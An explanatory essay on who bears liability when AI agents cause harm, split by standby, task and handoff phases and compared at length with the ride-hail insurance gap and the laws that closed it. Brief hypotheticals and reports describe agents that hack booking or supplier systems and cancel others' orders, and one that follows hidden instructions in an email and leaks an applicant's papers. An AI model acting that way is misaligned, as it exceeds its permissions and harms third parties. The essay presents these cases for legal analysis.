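# Who is responsible for an AI agent between tasks, during tasks and after handoff

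## Who is involved when an AI agent acts, and what are the phases of its work?

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions, such as sending messages or buying goods, with little step-by-step direction from a person. Businesses use agents to write code, answer customers and handle purchases, and individuals use them to book tables and flights. When an agent harms someone, the cause may lie with the company that made the model, the business that runs the agent, the person who asked for the work, or some combination. Courts, insurers and legislatures then have to divide the responsibility. They can divide it by time, according to whether the agent was waiting for work, doing it, or had already passed it to someone else. American legislatures did something similar for Uber and Lyft drivers, and this is the nearest precedent for a rule about agents that changes with the phase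 of the work.

### From answers to actions

A chatbot produces text, and a person decides what to do with it. In the example given in *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026), a user asks a chatbot to draft an email, then reads the draft and chooses whether to send it, so the chain of causes is short. If the user instead asks an agent to book the cheapest flight to a conference, the agent may search several airlines, enter the payment details and complete the booking before anyone looks again. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 prominent agents, likewise notes that chatbots often cause harm when a person acts on their output, whereas an agent can cause it directly.

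The user still picks the goal, but the agent is free to choose how to achieve it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) calls this freedom "solution autonomy". The agent can therefore cause harm in a way that nobody chose, even when the goal is harmless. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* gives an example from Australia, where a user asked his agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped another person from the class.

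Users can't always tell a chatbot from an agent. Staufer and colleagues point out that ChatGPT Agent answers questions and acts on websites through the same chat window, so users may not anticipate which requests will have consequences outside it.

### The parties, and a shop's purchasing agent

For example, a shop might use a purchasing agent. A software firm built and runs the agent, using a model from an AI laboratory. The shop has given the agent access to its stock records, its accounts with suppliers, a payment card and its inbox. Every 30 minutes the agent starts up and checks the stock. If an item has fallen below the level the shop set, the agent orders more from a supplier. At the end of each month it passes the accounts to an independent bookkeeper, who completes them.

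The laboratory is the model provider, which trains the model and supplies it to others. The software firm is the deployer, which builds the model into an agent and runs it for users. The shop is the user, on whose behalf the agent acts. A third party is anyone the agent harms who has no contract with the provider, the deployer or the user. The suppliers are not third parties, since they sell to the shop and can rely on the terms of sale.

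These labels vary between documents, and "deployer" is the easiest to misread. Reed and colleagues use it much as above, but they warn that the European Union's AI Act uses it for the party they call the user. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), uses the term the same way as the Act. In that paper, a business that puts an agent to work for its own purposes is a deployer, so the shop would be a deployer and the software firm would be a "system provider".

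Real supply chains often involve more than three parties. IMDA lists separate companies that make the tools an agent uses and the platforms on which firms build agents. Chains can also be shorter, as when OpenAI supplies both the model and the agent. Each party's responsibility depends on what it controls. The laboratory shapes the model's general behaviour and its built-in limits. The software firm decides which tools the agent has and when it must ask for approval, and the shop sets the goals and grants the permissions.

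The parties' knowledge does not closely match that control. Reed and colleagues observe that developers know how their models tend to fail but not how customers will use them. Deployers adapt the model for the setting where harm occurs, but they are often smaller and less technically capable than developers. Users understand their own business but may know nothing about weaknesses further up the supply chain. No one party knows all of this, which is a large part of why these cases are legally difficult.

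### Standby, task and handoff

The three phases below are working definitions, not legal categories. Each has markers that an outsider could look for in an interaction log, the time-stamped record of an agent's instructions, actions, approvals and permissions.

| Phase | What starts it | What ends it | Who can stop the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standby | The user or deployer switches the agent on, or a task ends and the agent keeps running | A user's instruction, or a condition the user set, opens a task; or someone switches the agent off | The user or deployer, by changing the schedule, the permissions or the power to run at all |
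| Task | The instruction arrives, or the condition comes true | The agent completes the work, abandons it or hands it over; or someone halts it | The user, if the product has a stop control; the deployer; sometimes the model provider, by cutting off access to the model |
| After handoff | The agent passes its work, or control of it, to a person or another agent | The recipient finishes the work or returns it | The recipient; the user or deployer only if they kept a way to take the work back |

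An agent on standby may still act. *Heartbeat migration*, a help page for the personal agent OpenClaw, describes a standard set-up that includes a "Proactive check", which by default runs every 30 minutes when the agent has nothing else to do. No one has to ask for each check, though the owner can edit, disable or remove the job. Among business products, Staufer and colleagues found six agents that can start work in response to an event, such as a new email or a database change, and carry it out without human involvement.

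The boundary between standby and task needs a rule. When the shop's agent checks the shelves, it stays in standby unless it finds a shortage, which starts a task. If a stranger's email tricks the waiting agent into doing something, the agent is still in standby by the markers above, because neither the shop nor anyone acting for it asked for the work. Others could draw the line differently, and a party with money at stake would probably do so.

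Software marks a handoff fairly clearly. OpenAI's developer guide *Orchestration and handoffs* distinguishes a handoff, in which control moves to a second agent, from "agents as tools", in which the first agent calls on a specialist for a limited job and keeps ownership of the reply. If the purchasing agent asks a translation agent to put a supplier's email into English, it is therefore still in its own task. The same test works for people. Asking the shopkeeper to approve an order is a pause within the task, while sending the accounts to the bookkeeper to finish is a handoff.

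The last column of the table describes what should be possible, which isn't always possible in practice. Staufer and colleagues found documented ways to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents they studied at the end of 2025. Four others ran autonomously with no documented stop option, and on some business platforms the only options were to stop every agent or withdraw the deployment. The survey relied on public documents, so it may have missed some controls. Model providers have even less fine-grained control. IMDA's working group noted that a laboratory can cut off a customer that reaches its model over the internet, but not one that has downloaded the model.

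An agent can also be in several phases at once. The bookkeeper may be finishing June's accounts while the agent places an order for July. The phase therefore has to describe the particular act that caused the harm. Yao similarly recommends that courts classify the harmful step rather than the whole incident.

In each phase, something could go wrong at the shop and harm a third party. During standby, at three in the morning, the shelves are full, but the agent also reads the inbox, where a stranger's email contains hidden instructions. The agent follows them and forwards a job applicant's personal papers to the stranger. During a task, a supplier has run out of an item, so the agent breaks into the supplier's ordering system and cancels another shop's order to fill its own. After handoff, the bookkeeper receives an unpaid bill that the agent entered against the wrong café, one with a similar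 name that never dealt with the shop. The bookkeeper doesn't check the entry and sends the café's name to a debt collector. The third parties are the applicant, the other shop and the café.

### What "who is responsible?" can mean

People who ask who is responsible for the applicant's lost papers may be asking any of four things.

They may want to know who had to prevent the loss. The software firm could have required approval before the agent sent files to an unknown address. The laboratory could have trained the model to resist hidden instructions, and the shop could have kept the agent out of the inbox. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the standard economic account of accident law, which places liability on the party that can reduce the expected harm most cheaply. Where several parties can each reduce it, a rule that spares one of them from liability gives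 that party too little reason to do so.

The applicant is more likely to care who pays first. Tracing fault through a model, an agent and a set of permissions takes time and expert evidence. IMDA's working group discussed a rule under which one party, picked for its financial capacity or its closeness to the events, would compensate the victim and then seek contributions from the others. Under that rule, the applicant would be paid without anyone having to decide who was at fault.

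The companies can settle afterwards who bears the final cost, though they will often have agreed this beforehand by contract. The software firm's terms might require the shop to reimburse it for any claim. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) summarises a legal statement by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group on English law and technology. The taskforce expects contracts to remain the main way of allocating AI risk within supply chains. A contract between the shop and the software firm can move the loss from one to the other, but the applicant never signed anything, so it ordinarily cannot bind the applicant or give them any rights.

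A legislature can require a party to carry insurance, whether or not that party is likely to be at fault, so that there is money to pay claims. Yao separates the question "who pays?" from "who is responsible and why?" and warns that insurance alone may weaken the incentive to take care.

Each answer can be a different party. A statute might require the software firm to carry insurance, the firm's insurer might pay the applicant, and the shop might bear the final cost because it had ignored a warning about the inbox.

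### The basic rules of liability

Negligence is liability for carelessness. It is the general default for harm done by AI agents in the United States, according to Lawfare, an American publication on law and security. The victim must show that the defendant had a duty to take care, failed to do so, and thereby caused a kind of loss that a reasonable person could have foreseen. A victim who cannot show what the laboratory, the software firm or the shop should have done differently will usually lose.

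Vicarious liability makes one person legally responsible for another's wrong. Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law*, a primer for members of the US Congress, gives the example of an employee who carelessly crashes a company car while on company business. The employer may have to pay, but ordinarily not if the employee was acting outside the scope of the job. An AI agent looks much like an employee in this situation, and Yao builds on that similarity. In English law, however, the UK taskforce concluded that an AI system has no legal personality, so no one can be vicariously liable for what the system itself does, SCL reports.

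Under strict product liability, the victim does not have to prove carelessness, only that a commercial seller sold a product, that the product was defective when sold, and that the defect caused the injury. One justification, according to the Congressional Research Service, is that a business is often better able to bear the cost. However, an AI agent may not count as a product. The English regime typically covers AI only when it is built into a physical object, which would exclude a purchasing agent that runs on a server.

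Apportionment divides a loss according to shares of fault, which is harder when an AI system is assigned a share. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, three participants who considered a case about a leaked manuscript each assigned 10% of the fault to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI system. The system cannot pay, so someone else must bear its 15%. If the deployer bears all of it, as an employer would bear an employee's share, the deployer's share rises to 55%. If the victim bears some of it, the victim's compensation shrinks.

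Where joint liability applies in full, the victim can recover the whole award from any one defendant, however small that defendant's share of the fault. Bloomberg Law's *Contributory Negligence and Apportionment of Fault* stresses that American states differ widely on this. If the deployer is 55% at fault and the user 35%, the victim could collect the full 90% from the deployer alone. FindLaw describes a right of contribution, which lets a defendant that has paid more than its share recover the excess from the others. Without joint liability, the victim must pursue each defendant for its own share, and loses the share of any defendant that has no money.

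### Why compare an agent with a ride-hail driver?

Ride-hail drivers use their own cars for both personal trips and paid rides. If a driver hit a pedestrian, who paid would depend on whether the app was off or the driver was waiting for a request, had accepted one, or was carrying a passenger. Waiting was the hard case because it could fall between the driver's own insurance policy and the company's. A purchasing agent between orders is in a similar position because it is running and able to do harm, but nobody has given it a job. British law on self-driving cars also ties responsibility to what is happening at the moment of the accident. The think tank interface describes how the law shifts liability from the person in the car towards the manufacturer or software developer when that person has no effective control of the driving. Ride-hail is the closer parallel for agents because its hard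 case involved a driver who was working for the company in one sense but not in another. Unlike a driver, though, an agent may be in several of these situations at once.

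## How did ride-hail drivers end up between two insurance policies?

Ride-hail companies such as Uber and Lyft, which American statutes call "transportation network companies", had insurance for paid rides, and their drivers had personal car insurance. Neither policy clearly covered a driver who had turned on the app and was waiting for a request.

Insurers and regulators divide a driver's time into numbered periods. The app is off in Period 0, and in Period 1 it is on and the driver is waiting. Period 2 starts when the driver accepts a ride, and Period 3 starts when the passenger gets in. The NAIC, the association of American state insurance regulators, defines Periods 1 to 3 this way in its white paper *Transportation Network Company Insurance Principles for Legislators and Regulators* (2015).

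Some early sources number the periods differently. *Uber-Complicated*, a law firm's article in the National Law Review from early 2016, uses "period 1" for the time when the app is off and "period 2" for all the time when the app is on and the car has no passenger. Its period 2 covers both Period 1 and Period 2 of the usual scheme.

At the end of 2013, a driver for UberX, Uber's service for people driving their own cars, had roughly this cover:

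| Period | What the driver is doing | Driver's personal policy | Uber's $1 million policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | App off | Covers ordinary driving | Does not apply |
| 1 | App on, waiting for a request | Depends on the wording | Does not apply |
| 2 | Ride accepted, driving to the passenger | Usually excludes the loss | Applies |
| 3 | Passenger in the car | Usually excludes the loss | Applies |

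### How both insurers could refuse

Most personal car insurance policies have a "livery" exclusion, a clause that removes coverage for losses that occur while carrying people for pay. Insurers wrote these clauses because carrying paying passengers adds risks that their prices did not allow for. NAIC points out that other policyholders would otherwise subsidise the few who drove for money.

The clauses were older than the apps, and their wording varied. The California Department of Insurance compared six of them in a spring 2014 white paper. One insurer excluded any car that the policyholder was driving "while available for hire by the public", which would probably exclude a driver waiting for a request. Another excluded a car only while it carried people or property for a charge, which seemed to leave drivers covered in Period 1. California had nearly 100 car insurers, and whether a waiting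 driver was covered depended on which one had sold the policy.

Uber's policy was narrower and applied only when the driver had accepted a request or had a passenger in the car, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Uber ride-sharing service upgrades insurance coverage* (2014). It paid only what the driver's own insurance did not. In *Blurred Lines*, a 2014 study for the think tank R Street, Lehmann takes this structure as a sign that the companies expected personal insurers to pay. A lender that worked with Uber told prospective UberX drivers that they needed only "standard vehicle insurance".

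Suppose a driver hit someone during Period 1. The driver's personal insurer could refuse the claim if it found out that the app was on, because it could treat the car as available for hire. The company's insurer could also refuse, because the driver had not accepted a ride. Both insurers might be reading their own contracts fairly, and nothing obliged them to agree on when the driver's work began. The victim would then have a claim only against the driver's own assets.

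The Department thought it possible but unlikely that both insurers would refuse a claim. Personal insurers had paid some claims from drivers who were carrying passengers and refused others, and an insurer with only $30,000 at stake might pay rather than go to court over the exclusion. The companies told the Department that refusals were "extremely rare". Even so, a victim might have to pursue two insurers to find out which would pay, and the Department thought this would be hardest for people without a lawyer.

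Drivers could have bought commercial insurance, which covers a taxi around the clock, but the price put most part-timers off. Lehmann compares $8,000 to $10,000 a year for commercial cover with an average of $797 for a personal policy in 2011, although the commercial figure comes from a Yahoo Answers page. Drivers who told their personal insurer about the work risked losing their policy, since some insurers said they would cancel it, according to Route Fifty's *A Coverage Dispute Between Uber, Lyft and Insurers Leaves Drivers Exposed*. An official from the San Francisco District Attorney's office testified in March 2014 that some drivers were hiding the work from their insurers, which he considered insurance fraud.

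### The death of Sofia Liu

At about 8 p.m. on 31 December 2013, Syed Muzaffar drove into a family of three in a crosswalk in San Francisco's Tenderloin district. The crash killed six-year-old Sofia Liu and injured her mother and five-year-old brother. *Uber reaches tentative settlement in wrongful death lawsuit* (Kokalitcheva, 2015) reports that Muzaffar was driving around waiting for a request. He had no passenger and had not accepted a ride, so the crash fell in Period 1.

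Uber closed Muzaffar's account and, in a statement quoted by Autoblog (2014), denied that he had been "providing services on the Uber system at the time of the accident". The girl's family sued Uber and Muzaffar in late January 2014 (Claims Journal, *Uber Sued for Wrongful Death of San Francisco Girl*, 2014).

The family mainly argued that Uber was vicariously liable because Muzaffar was its agent, employee or partner. According to Lehmann, who quotes from the court papers, they pointed to Uber's screening of drivers and its power to remove them from the system. They also blamed Uber for its own conduct. Drivers had to use the app at the wheel, and the family alleged that this had helped cause the crash and that Uber should have known it broke California's law on texting while driving. This claim did not depend on Muzaffar being an employee or being on a trip.

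In its answer, filed in May 2014, Uber listed 22 defences and denied that Muzaffar had ever been its employee. Uber said he had no reason to touch the app because he was not carrying a passenger, driving to one or receiving a request, and that the screen showed only a map with his location.

The Lius may not have been refused under both policies. Uber said that Muzaffar's personal insurer had offered the full amount of his policy, according to KQED's *UberX, Lyft Expand Driver Insurance*, but its spokesman declined to give the San Francisco Bay Guardian proof. The family's lawyer, Christopher Dolan, said the policy was capped at $30,000. The mother's medical bills alone came to $500,000, CBS News' *Family Of 6-Year-Old Girl Killed By Uber Driver In San Francisco* (2015) later reported, and the city's taxi director guessed that the whole suit might be worth about $20 million.

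For the Lius, then, the more immediate problem was the size of the only policy available. By Uber's own account, its $1 million policy would have been available for the same injuries if Muzaffar had accepted a ride just before the crash (Mangalindan, 2014, *Driver liability issues raise questions for car-sharing startups*).

### Why California's 2013 rules had not prevented the dispute

Only three months earlier, California had become the first place to regulate ride-hail companies. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision Adopting Rules and Regulations to Protect Public Safety* (2013) required each ride-hail company, or transportation network company (TNC), to carry at least $1 million of liability insurance per incident for drivers "while they are providing TNC services". The insurance rule did not specify when those services began.

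The Commission later pointed the Department of Insurance to another passage, which allowed drivers to carry only passengers who had booked through the app. In the Commission's view, this meant the services began when a driver accepted a booking. Some companies had argued that the services began only when the passenger got in, which would have left Period 2 outside the rule as well. On the Commission's reading, Uber had no duty to insure Muzaffar at the time of the crash.

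Before the Commission adopted the rules, the personal insurers' California trade association, whose members included State Farm and Allstate, warned that a standard policy would not cover a car carrying passengers for a fee. The Commission replied that its required insurance would apply even if the driver's personal insurance did not. That answered the concern for drivers with a passenger, but companies were not required to insure drivers waiting for a request.

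The Department of Insurance had also urged the Commission to make the companies' insurance primary, so that it would pay first. The Commission instead let the companies' policies pay from the first dollar only where the driver's policy did not cover the claim, which the Department had called a workable second choice that protected victims less. Primary insurance would have saved some victims from having to search for the right insurer, but on its own it would not have helped the Lius, because it would have started at the same undefined moment. The Commission also accepted the policies under seal, so outsiders could not check when cover began.

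After the crash, Robert Passmore of the Property Casualty Insurers Association of America, a trade group, complained in Insurance Journal's *Transportation Network Companies, Uber Gap Worries Insurers* that the rule "doesn't say when they pay." The Department advised the Commission to extend the $1 million requirement to Period 1. In March 2014, the Commission asked for comments on a definition based on whether the app was open.

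SFMTA and the city's airport supported closing the gap but doubted that an open app was a good enough test. One company, Wingz, had taken bookings by email hours or days ahead, and companies might differ on when their apps counted as open. The city wanted a definition that also covered drivers who were available to take rides in other ways. JD Supra reports that the companies objected to the whole idea, arguing that drivers would abuse the app to get more insurance. By June the Commission was proposing $1 million of cover whenever the app was on, according to Carrier Management (2014), but in September the legislature passed a law that instead set lower amounts for Period 1.

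### What Uber's contingent coverage changed

On 14 March 2014, before regulators acted, Uber announced a new policy for drivers who had the app on but had not accepted a ride. The policy paid up to $50,000 for one person's injuries, $100,000 for all injuries in a crash and $25,000 for property damage. Carrier Management reported that Uber's chief executive, Travis Kalanick, said the company had matched the highest minimum that any state required of drivers. Lyft announced similar cover the same day.

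The new insurance was contingent, meaning it paid only if the driver's personal insurer declined the claim or paid nothing (Auto Rental News, 2014). For Uber's drivers, this removed the worst outcome, in which both insurers refused to pay and the victim could sue only the driver.

Dolan called the announcement a "sham PR stunt". Uber's policy did little about the size of the payment, and victims could receive more if the driver's personal insurer refused their claim than if it accepted. Suppose a waiting driver with California's minimum insurance badly injured two people. If the personal insurer refused the claim, Uber's policy could pay them up to $100,000 in total. If the personal insurer accepted it, they would get at most $30,000 in total, and nothing from Uber's policy. If Muzaffar's insurer did offer his full limits, Uber's policy would not have helped the Lius even if it had existed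 on the night of the crash.

The Department noted that no law required Uber to keep the cover for Period 1 or other companies to buy similar cover. Because the policy was contingent, a victim still had to get an answer from the driver's insurer before making a claim on it.

Passmore took the announcement as an admission. "This announcement makes our point," he told Carrier Management. Insurers had always argued that ride-hailing needed its own insurance for the whole time a driver was available. Uber said that most personal policies would cover a waiting driver and that the new policy dealt with unclear wording in some of them. Buying the insurance did not commit Uber to accepting fault, and it continued to deny in court that it was liable for Sofia's death.

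### Was a waiting driver at work?

Personal insurers argued that drivers waiting for requests were a greater risk because they looked at their phones, hurried towards busy areas and spent more time in city traffic than people driving to an office. A study by the consultancy Pinnacle Actuarial Resources, which NAIC cites, estimated that Period 1 cover would cost $100 to $200 for someone who drove about 1,000 miles a year for a ride-hail company, and an extra $3,000 for a full-time driver in San Francisco. Passmore's trade group had commissioned the study, so the estimate was not neutral. But it seems hard to deny that someone who spends all day circling a city centre is a greater risk than the average policyholder.

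The companies answered that a waiting driver was a private motorist, alone in a car that the personal insurer had already agreed to cover. Uber compared its drivers with pizza couriers and estate agents, who also use their own cars for work. The companies also presented themselves as services that matched riders with drivers, and Uber's terms stated that it did not provide transportation services.

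The companies' better argument was that an open app shows that a driver is available, but not why the driver is on the road. Someone could leave the app on during a trip to the supermarket, ignore every request and still have the company's insurance in a crash. The companies told the Commission that they would end up paying for accidents unrelated to their services. It's hard to see how a rule based only on the app could avoid this, although the Lius alleged that Muzaffar was looking for passengers.

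The Lius' lawyers argued that Uber benefited from every driver who logged on, even one who got no fare that evening. Uber showed its customers a map of nearby cars, and a fuller map made the service more attractive. Each driver therefore gave Uber "an economic benefit, and competitive advantage," according to the complaint, which Lehmann quotes. The lawyers were replying to the claim that Muzaffar was just another motorist, since other motorists did not appear on Uber's map.

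Courts also look at control, so benefit alone would probably not have made Uber vicariously liable. In December 2013, in a separate suit by Uber drivers over tips, federal judge Edward Chen found it plausible that the drivers were employees. He added that this would be harder to maintain if Uber did not control their hours, their area or which requests they took. Drivers are free to make most of those choices while they wait for a request.

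The three arguments conflict less than they seem to, because a waiting driver could be riskier than a private motorist, valuable to the company and largely outside its control. Each side had based its argument on the fact that shifted the cost to someone else.

### The settlement, and who paid for it

The Lius and Uber settled in July 2015, so the court never decided whether Uber was responsible for a driver between rides. The family asked the court to keep the terms sealed to protect Sofia's brother. In the criminal case, a San Francisco jury convicted Muzaffar of misdemeanor vehicular manslaughter in August 2018 (Shoot, 2018, *Ex-Uber Driver Convicted of Vehicular Manslaughter in San Francisco Lawsuit*).

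Uber's insurers then disagreed over who had to pay, according to a December 2015 order in *Evanston Insurance Company v. Uber Technologies, Inc*, from the US District Court for the Northern District of California. Uber had bought its own liability insurance in three layers. National Union provided the bottom layer, which included a business car policy with a $1 million limit. Evanston provided the next $5 million, and First Mercury provided the layer above that. National Union accepted the Liu claim under its car policy, along with a claim from a pedestrian hit by a taxi driver who had been logged on to Uber. Evanston and First Mercury refused both.

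Evanston sued Uber in September 2015, asking the court to declare that the insurer owed nothing towards the Liu settlement. According to *Uber Can't Get Coverage For Fatal Crash, Excess Insurer Says* (Lowrey, 2015), Evanston argued that its policy covered technology, not taxi operations. It relied on clauses that limited cover to twelve office locations and excluded car use away from them. Uber replied that Evanston had refused coverage in bad faith and that, if the wording did exclude the crash, the court should correct it to match what the two companies had agreed.

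Judge William Alsup refused to dismiss Uber's bad-faith claim against Evanston. Evanston's policy provided coverage above two National Union policies, one for general business risks and one for cars, and he thought the office clauses made sense only for the general business policy. On Evanston's reading, the car insurance would have covered only crashes in the hallways of Uber's offices, which he called "absurd". This early ruling did not decide whether Evanston had to pay.

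None of the clauses in that ruling depended on whether Muzaffar was waiting or on a trip. With a clear definition of Period 1, the Lius might have known which insurer to approach, but Evanston could still have argued that it had insured an office-based technology business. Evanston and Uber dropped their claims against each other in July 2016, and each paid its own costs under the US District Court's *Stipulation of Dismissal*. No court ruled on which of them owed the money.

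## How did legislatures close the ride-hail gap, and what did they leave open?

While the Lius' suit was still before the court, legislatures dealt with the narrower problem of insurance. Colorado passed the first law in June 2014, and California followed in September. In March 2015, Uber and several large car insurers agreed on a model bill, and many other states based their laws on it. All of these laws require somebody to insure drivers from the moment they turn on the app. The laws do not determine who was at fault in a crash, and companies, insurers and lawyers were still arguing over the amounts in 2026.

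### Colorado, California and the model bill

Colorado's Senate Bill 14-125, as codified in the *2016 Colorado Revised Statutes*, set two levels of insurance. It required at least $1 million of primary liability insurance during a ride. When a driver was logged in but not on a ride, it required $50,000 for one person's injuries, $100,000 for all injuries in a crash and $30,000 for property damage, which insurers shorten to 50/100/30. Either the driver or the ride-hail company could buy this lower coverage, as full-time commercial insurance, an addition to the driver's personal policy, or a policy in the company's name. In *Colorado's New Ride Sharing Law Takes Effect*, the Property Casualty Insurers Association of America, a trade group, called the law the first in the nation to close the ride-hail gap.

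The legislature ordered the state's Division of Insurance to study by January 2015 whether the lower amounts were right. NAIC reports that the study was inconclusive because there was too little credible data on losses. The Division kept the amounts unchanged until better data became available.

California's figures came out of hard bargaining. Two insurers' associations sponsored Assembly Bill 2293, according to the California Senate's *AB 2293* (2014). The R Street Institute's *California Senate panel lowers insurance requirement for TNCs* describes a version that treated drivers as working commercially whenever they were logged in and available, and set the minimum liability cover at $750,000. The final text, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2293* (2014), required 50/100/30 for a waiting driver, plus $200,000 of excess cover, which pays once the first layer runs out. The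 excess cover had been $500,000 until the last amendments, on 26 August.

In return, the same package of changes gave insurers a "firewall" that kept ride-hail claims away from personal policies, according to Insurance Journal's *Uber, Lyft, Legislature Give Nod to California Rideshare Bill* (2014). The bill then passed the Senate 30 to 4 and the Assembly 67 to 0 (Insurance Journal's *California Governor Signs Ridesharing Bill* (2014)), and its insurance rules took effect on 1 July 2015.

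Both industries wanted to avoid repeating this fight in every state. In a Q&A accompanying the *TNC Insurance Compromise Model Bill* (2015), its supporters explained that Uber's "essential elements" had turned out to be close to the insurers' draft. Lyft, Allstate, State Farm and others signed the letter to policymakers that Uber published in *Introducing the TNC Insurance Compromise Model Bill*.

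The model bill set the Period 1 minimum at 50/100/25. Its supporters noted that the first six jurisdictions to legislate had chosen almost the same figures. California, Colorado and Utah required $30,000 for property damage, while Illinois, Virginia and the District of Columbia required $25,000. The model bill's limits also matched Uber's contingent policy of March 2014, which the company had based on the highest state minimum for ordinary drivers. The national figure for waiting drivers therefore seems to come from the rules for private motorists, not from any measurement of what waiting drivers do.

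In July 2015 the National Council of Insurance Legislators (NCOIL), a body of state legislators that drafts model laws, adopted its own version with small changes. By October 2023 at least 51 states and territories had passed insurance rules for ride-hail companies, many of them following this pattern, according to NAIC (2023).

### How the design works

The Colorado law, the California law and the model bill share most of their provisions, but some of the differences could decide a claim.

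| | Colorado | California | Model bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period 1 | Logged in, not on a ride | From log-on to acceptance, and again from the end of a ride to the next acceptance or log-off | Logged on and available, not on a ride |
| Minimum in Period 1 | 50/100/30 | 50/100/30, plus $200,000 excess | 50/100/25 |
| Minimum in Periods 2 and 3 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| If the driver was supposed to buy the cover | The company must verify that the driver has bought it | The company must verify it, and must provide the cover if it lapses | The company's insurance pays if the driver's has lapsed or falls short |
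| Driver's personal policy | Need not cover a logged-in driver | Does not cover a logged-in driver unless it expressly provides for it | May exclude a logged-in driver |
| Times the company must share | Relevant times while the driver was logged in | Precise log-on and log-off times | Log-on and log-off times for 12 hours either side of the crash |

The periods depend on events in the app, so nobody has to work out why the driver was on the road. The companies had objected to this because their insurance would also cover drivers running private errands with the app on. Insurers replied, according to an NAIC footnote, that a company could quickly shut off drivers who were not accepting rides.

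California requires full ride coverage until the driver completes the transaction in the app or the ride is over, whichever is later. The model bill requires it only until the last passenger leaves the car. If a driver drops off a passenger, pulls away and hits a cyclist before closing the trip in the app, the minimum coverage is still $1 million in California but $50,000 for that cyclist under the model bill.

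The rule on who pays first probably helped victims most. Uber's 2014 policy for waiting drivers paid only after the driver's personal insurer had declined the claim. California and the model bill both prohibit that arrangement, so the injured person can go straight to the insurer that covers ride-hail work. Colorado also required primary cover, but its law divides the claim among policies if several apply to one crash.

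An insurer with a duty to defend may have to pay the driver's lawyers even if it never has to pay the claim itself. In California, only the insurer providing the Period 1 cover has this duty while the driver is waiting. NAIC pointed out that Colorado's law had no rule on the duty, and that California's might still make two insurers share it if the driver's personal policy expressly covered ride-hail work.

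A driver who is allowed to buy the insurance may miss a payment. If the driver's cover has lapsed, California and the model bill require the company or its insurer to pay "beginning with the first dollar of a claim", so the victim doesn't suffer from an arrangement between the driver and the company that the victim knew nothing about.

In exchange, the model bill lets personal insurers exclude coverage whenever a driver is logged in to a ride-hail app, even where state law otherwise requires every motorist to carry insurance. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard policy wording that many American insurers use, had an exclusion for a car "while it is being used as a public or livery conveyance", which left room for argument about a driver with an empty car. In 2015 ISO planned to replace this with an exclusion that applied whenever the policyholder was logged in to a ride-hail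 app as a driver. If a personal insurer pays a claim that its policy excluded, it can recover the money from the insurers that should have paid.

California went further than the model bill by treating a personal policy that didn't mention ride-hailing as providing no cover from log-on to log-off. The model bill contained no presumption either way, which its supporters described as the biggest difference from the insurers' own draft. In states that followed the model bill, old and vaguely worded policies stayed open to interpretation. That ambiguity matters much less once another policy has to pay first, but it could still affect whether a badly injured person can collect from two policies.

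Consumer groups and Rhode Island's insurance department worried about drivers who forget to switch off the app. Under a complete exclusion, these drivers lose the protection they pay for, including cover for damage to their own cars. The model bill did not require anyone to replace that cover. Insurers began selling add-ons to fill these gaps. USAA planned one in Colorado, for about $6 to $8 a month, that extended a member's existing cover through Period 1. ISO's add-ons would cover Period 1, or Periods 1 and 2, but not the time when a passenger is in the car.

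The companies also had to warn drivers in writing that their personal policies "will not" provide cover, in California, or "might not", under the model bill. Both warnings were accurate, given how each law treated personal policies. A driver who reads the warning at least knows to ask about an add-on.

After a crash, the company must also tell the insurers involved when the driver logged on and off. Under the model bill, drivers must tell the police, insurers and other directly involved parties, if asked, whether they were logged on or on a ride at the time. Log-on times distinguish a private trip from Period 1, but the time the driver accepted a ride has a much larger financial effect, because acceptance raises the required coverage from $50,000 to $1 million. Neither California's law nor the model bill explicitly lists the acceptance time among those the company must disclose, though the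 model bill's general duty to share "relevant information" presumably covers it.

### One pedestrian with a $300,000 injury

Suppose a driver carelessly hits a pedestrian, causing $300,000 in losses. The driver has no savings and only the minimum insurance. Before the reforms, California required ordinary motorists to carry just $15,000 in coverage for one person's injuries, according to *SB 371* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Insurance's analysis of a later bill.

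| When the crash happens | What pays | Pedestrian receives | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period 1, end of 2013, personal insurer refuses | Nothing | $0 | $300,000 |
| Period 1, end of 2013, personal insurer accepts | $15,000 personal policy | $15,000 | $285,000 |
| Period 1, under the model bill | $50,000 primary cover | $50,000 | $250,000 |
| Period 1, under California's 2014 law | $50,000 primary cover plus $200,000 excess | $250,000 | $50,000 |
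| Period 2, under either | $1 million primary cover | $300,000 | $0 |

The model bill's $100,000 limit for all injuries in a crash doesn't help here, because the limit for one person is $50,000. California's excess layer accounts for most of the difference in coverage. If the same driver hit two pedestrians and each had $300,000 of losses, the model bill's minimum would provide $100,000 between them and California's would provide $300,000.

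The reforms ended the worst outcome, in which no insurer paid at all, but coverage still jumps when a driver accepts a ride. In a state with the model bill's minimum, this pedestrian is $250,000 better off if the driver tapped "accept" a second before the crash, even though the injury is the same and the driving very likely is too.

The protection will also look weaker over time as the minimum for ordinary motorists rises. California raised that minimum to 30/60/15 in January 2025 and will raise it to 50/100/25 in 2035, but its Period 1 minimum is the same as in 2014. Unless the legislature changes the Period 1 minimum, the primary injury cover required for a waiting ride-hail driver in 2035 will be no higher than for other motorists, and only the excess layer will provide extra cover.

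### Insurance without an answer about fault

In every case in that table, the driver was careless. A $1 million liability policy covers only what the driver legally owes, so it may pay nothing to a pedestrian who ran into the road. The statutes changed where the money comes from once someone is liable, but left courts to set the rules on who is liable.

California's law explicitly does not limit a ride-hail company's own liability for damages above the required insurance. The pedestrian who is still $50,000 short can therefore sue Uber and argue that it was vicariously liable or careless itself, though the suit may well fail. Similarly, NAIC noted that the outcome of the lawsuits over whether drivers were employees would not affect the insurance that companies should have to provide to protect the public.

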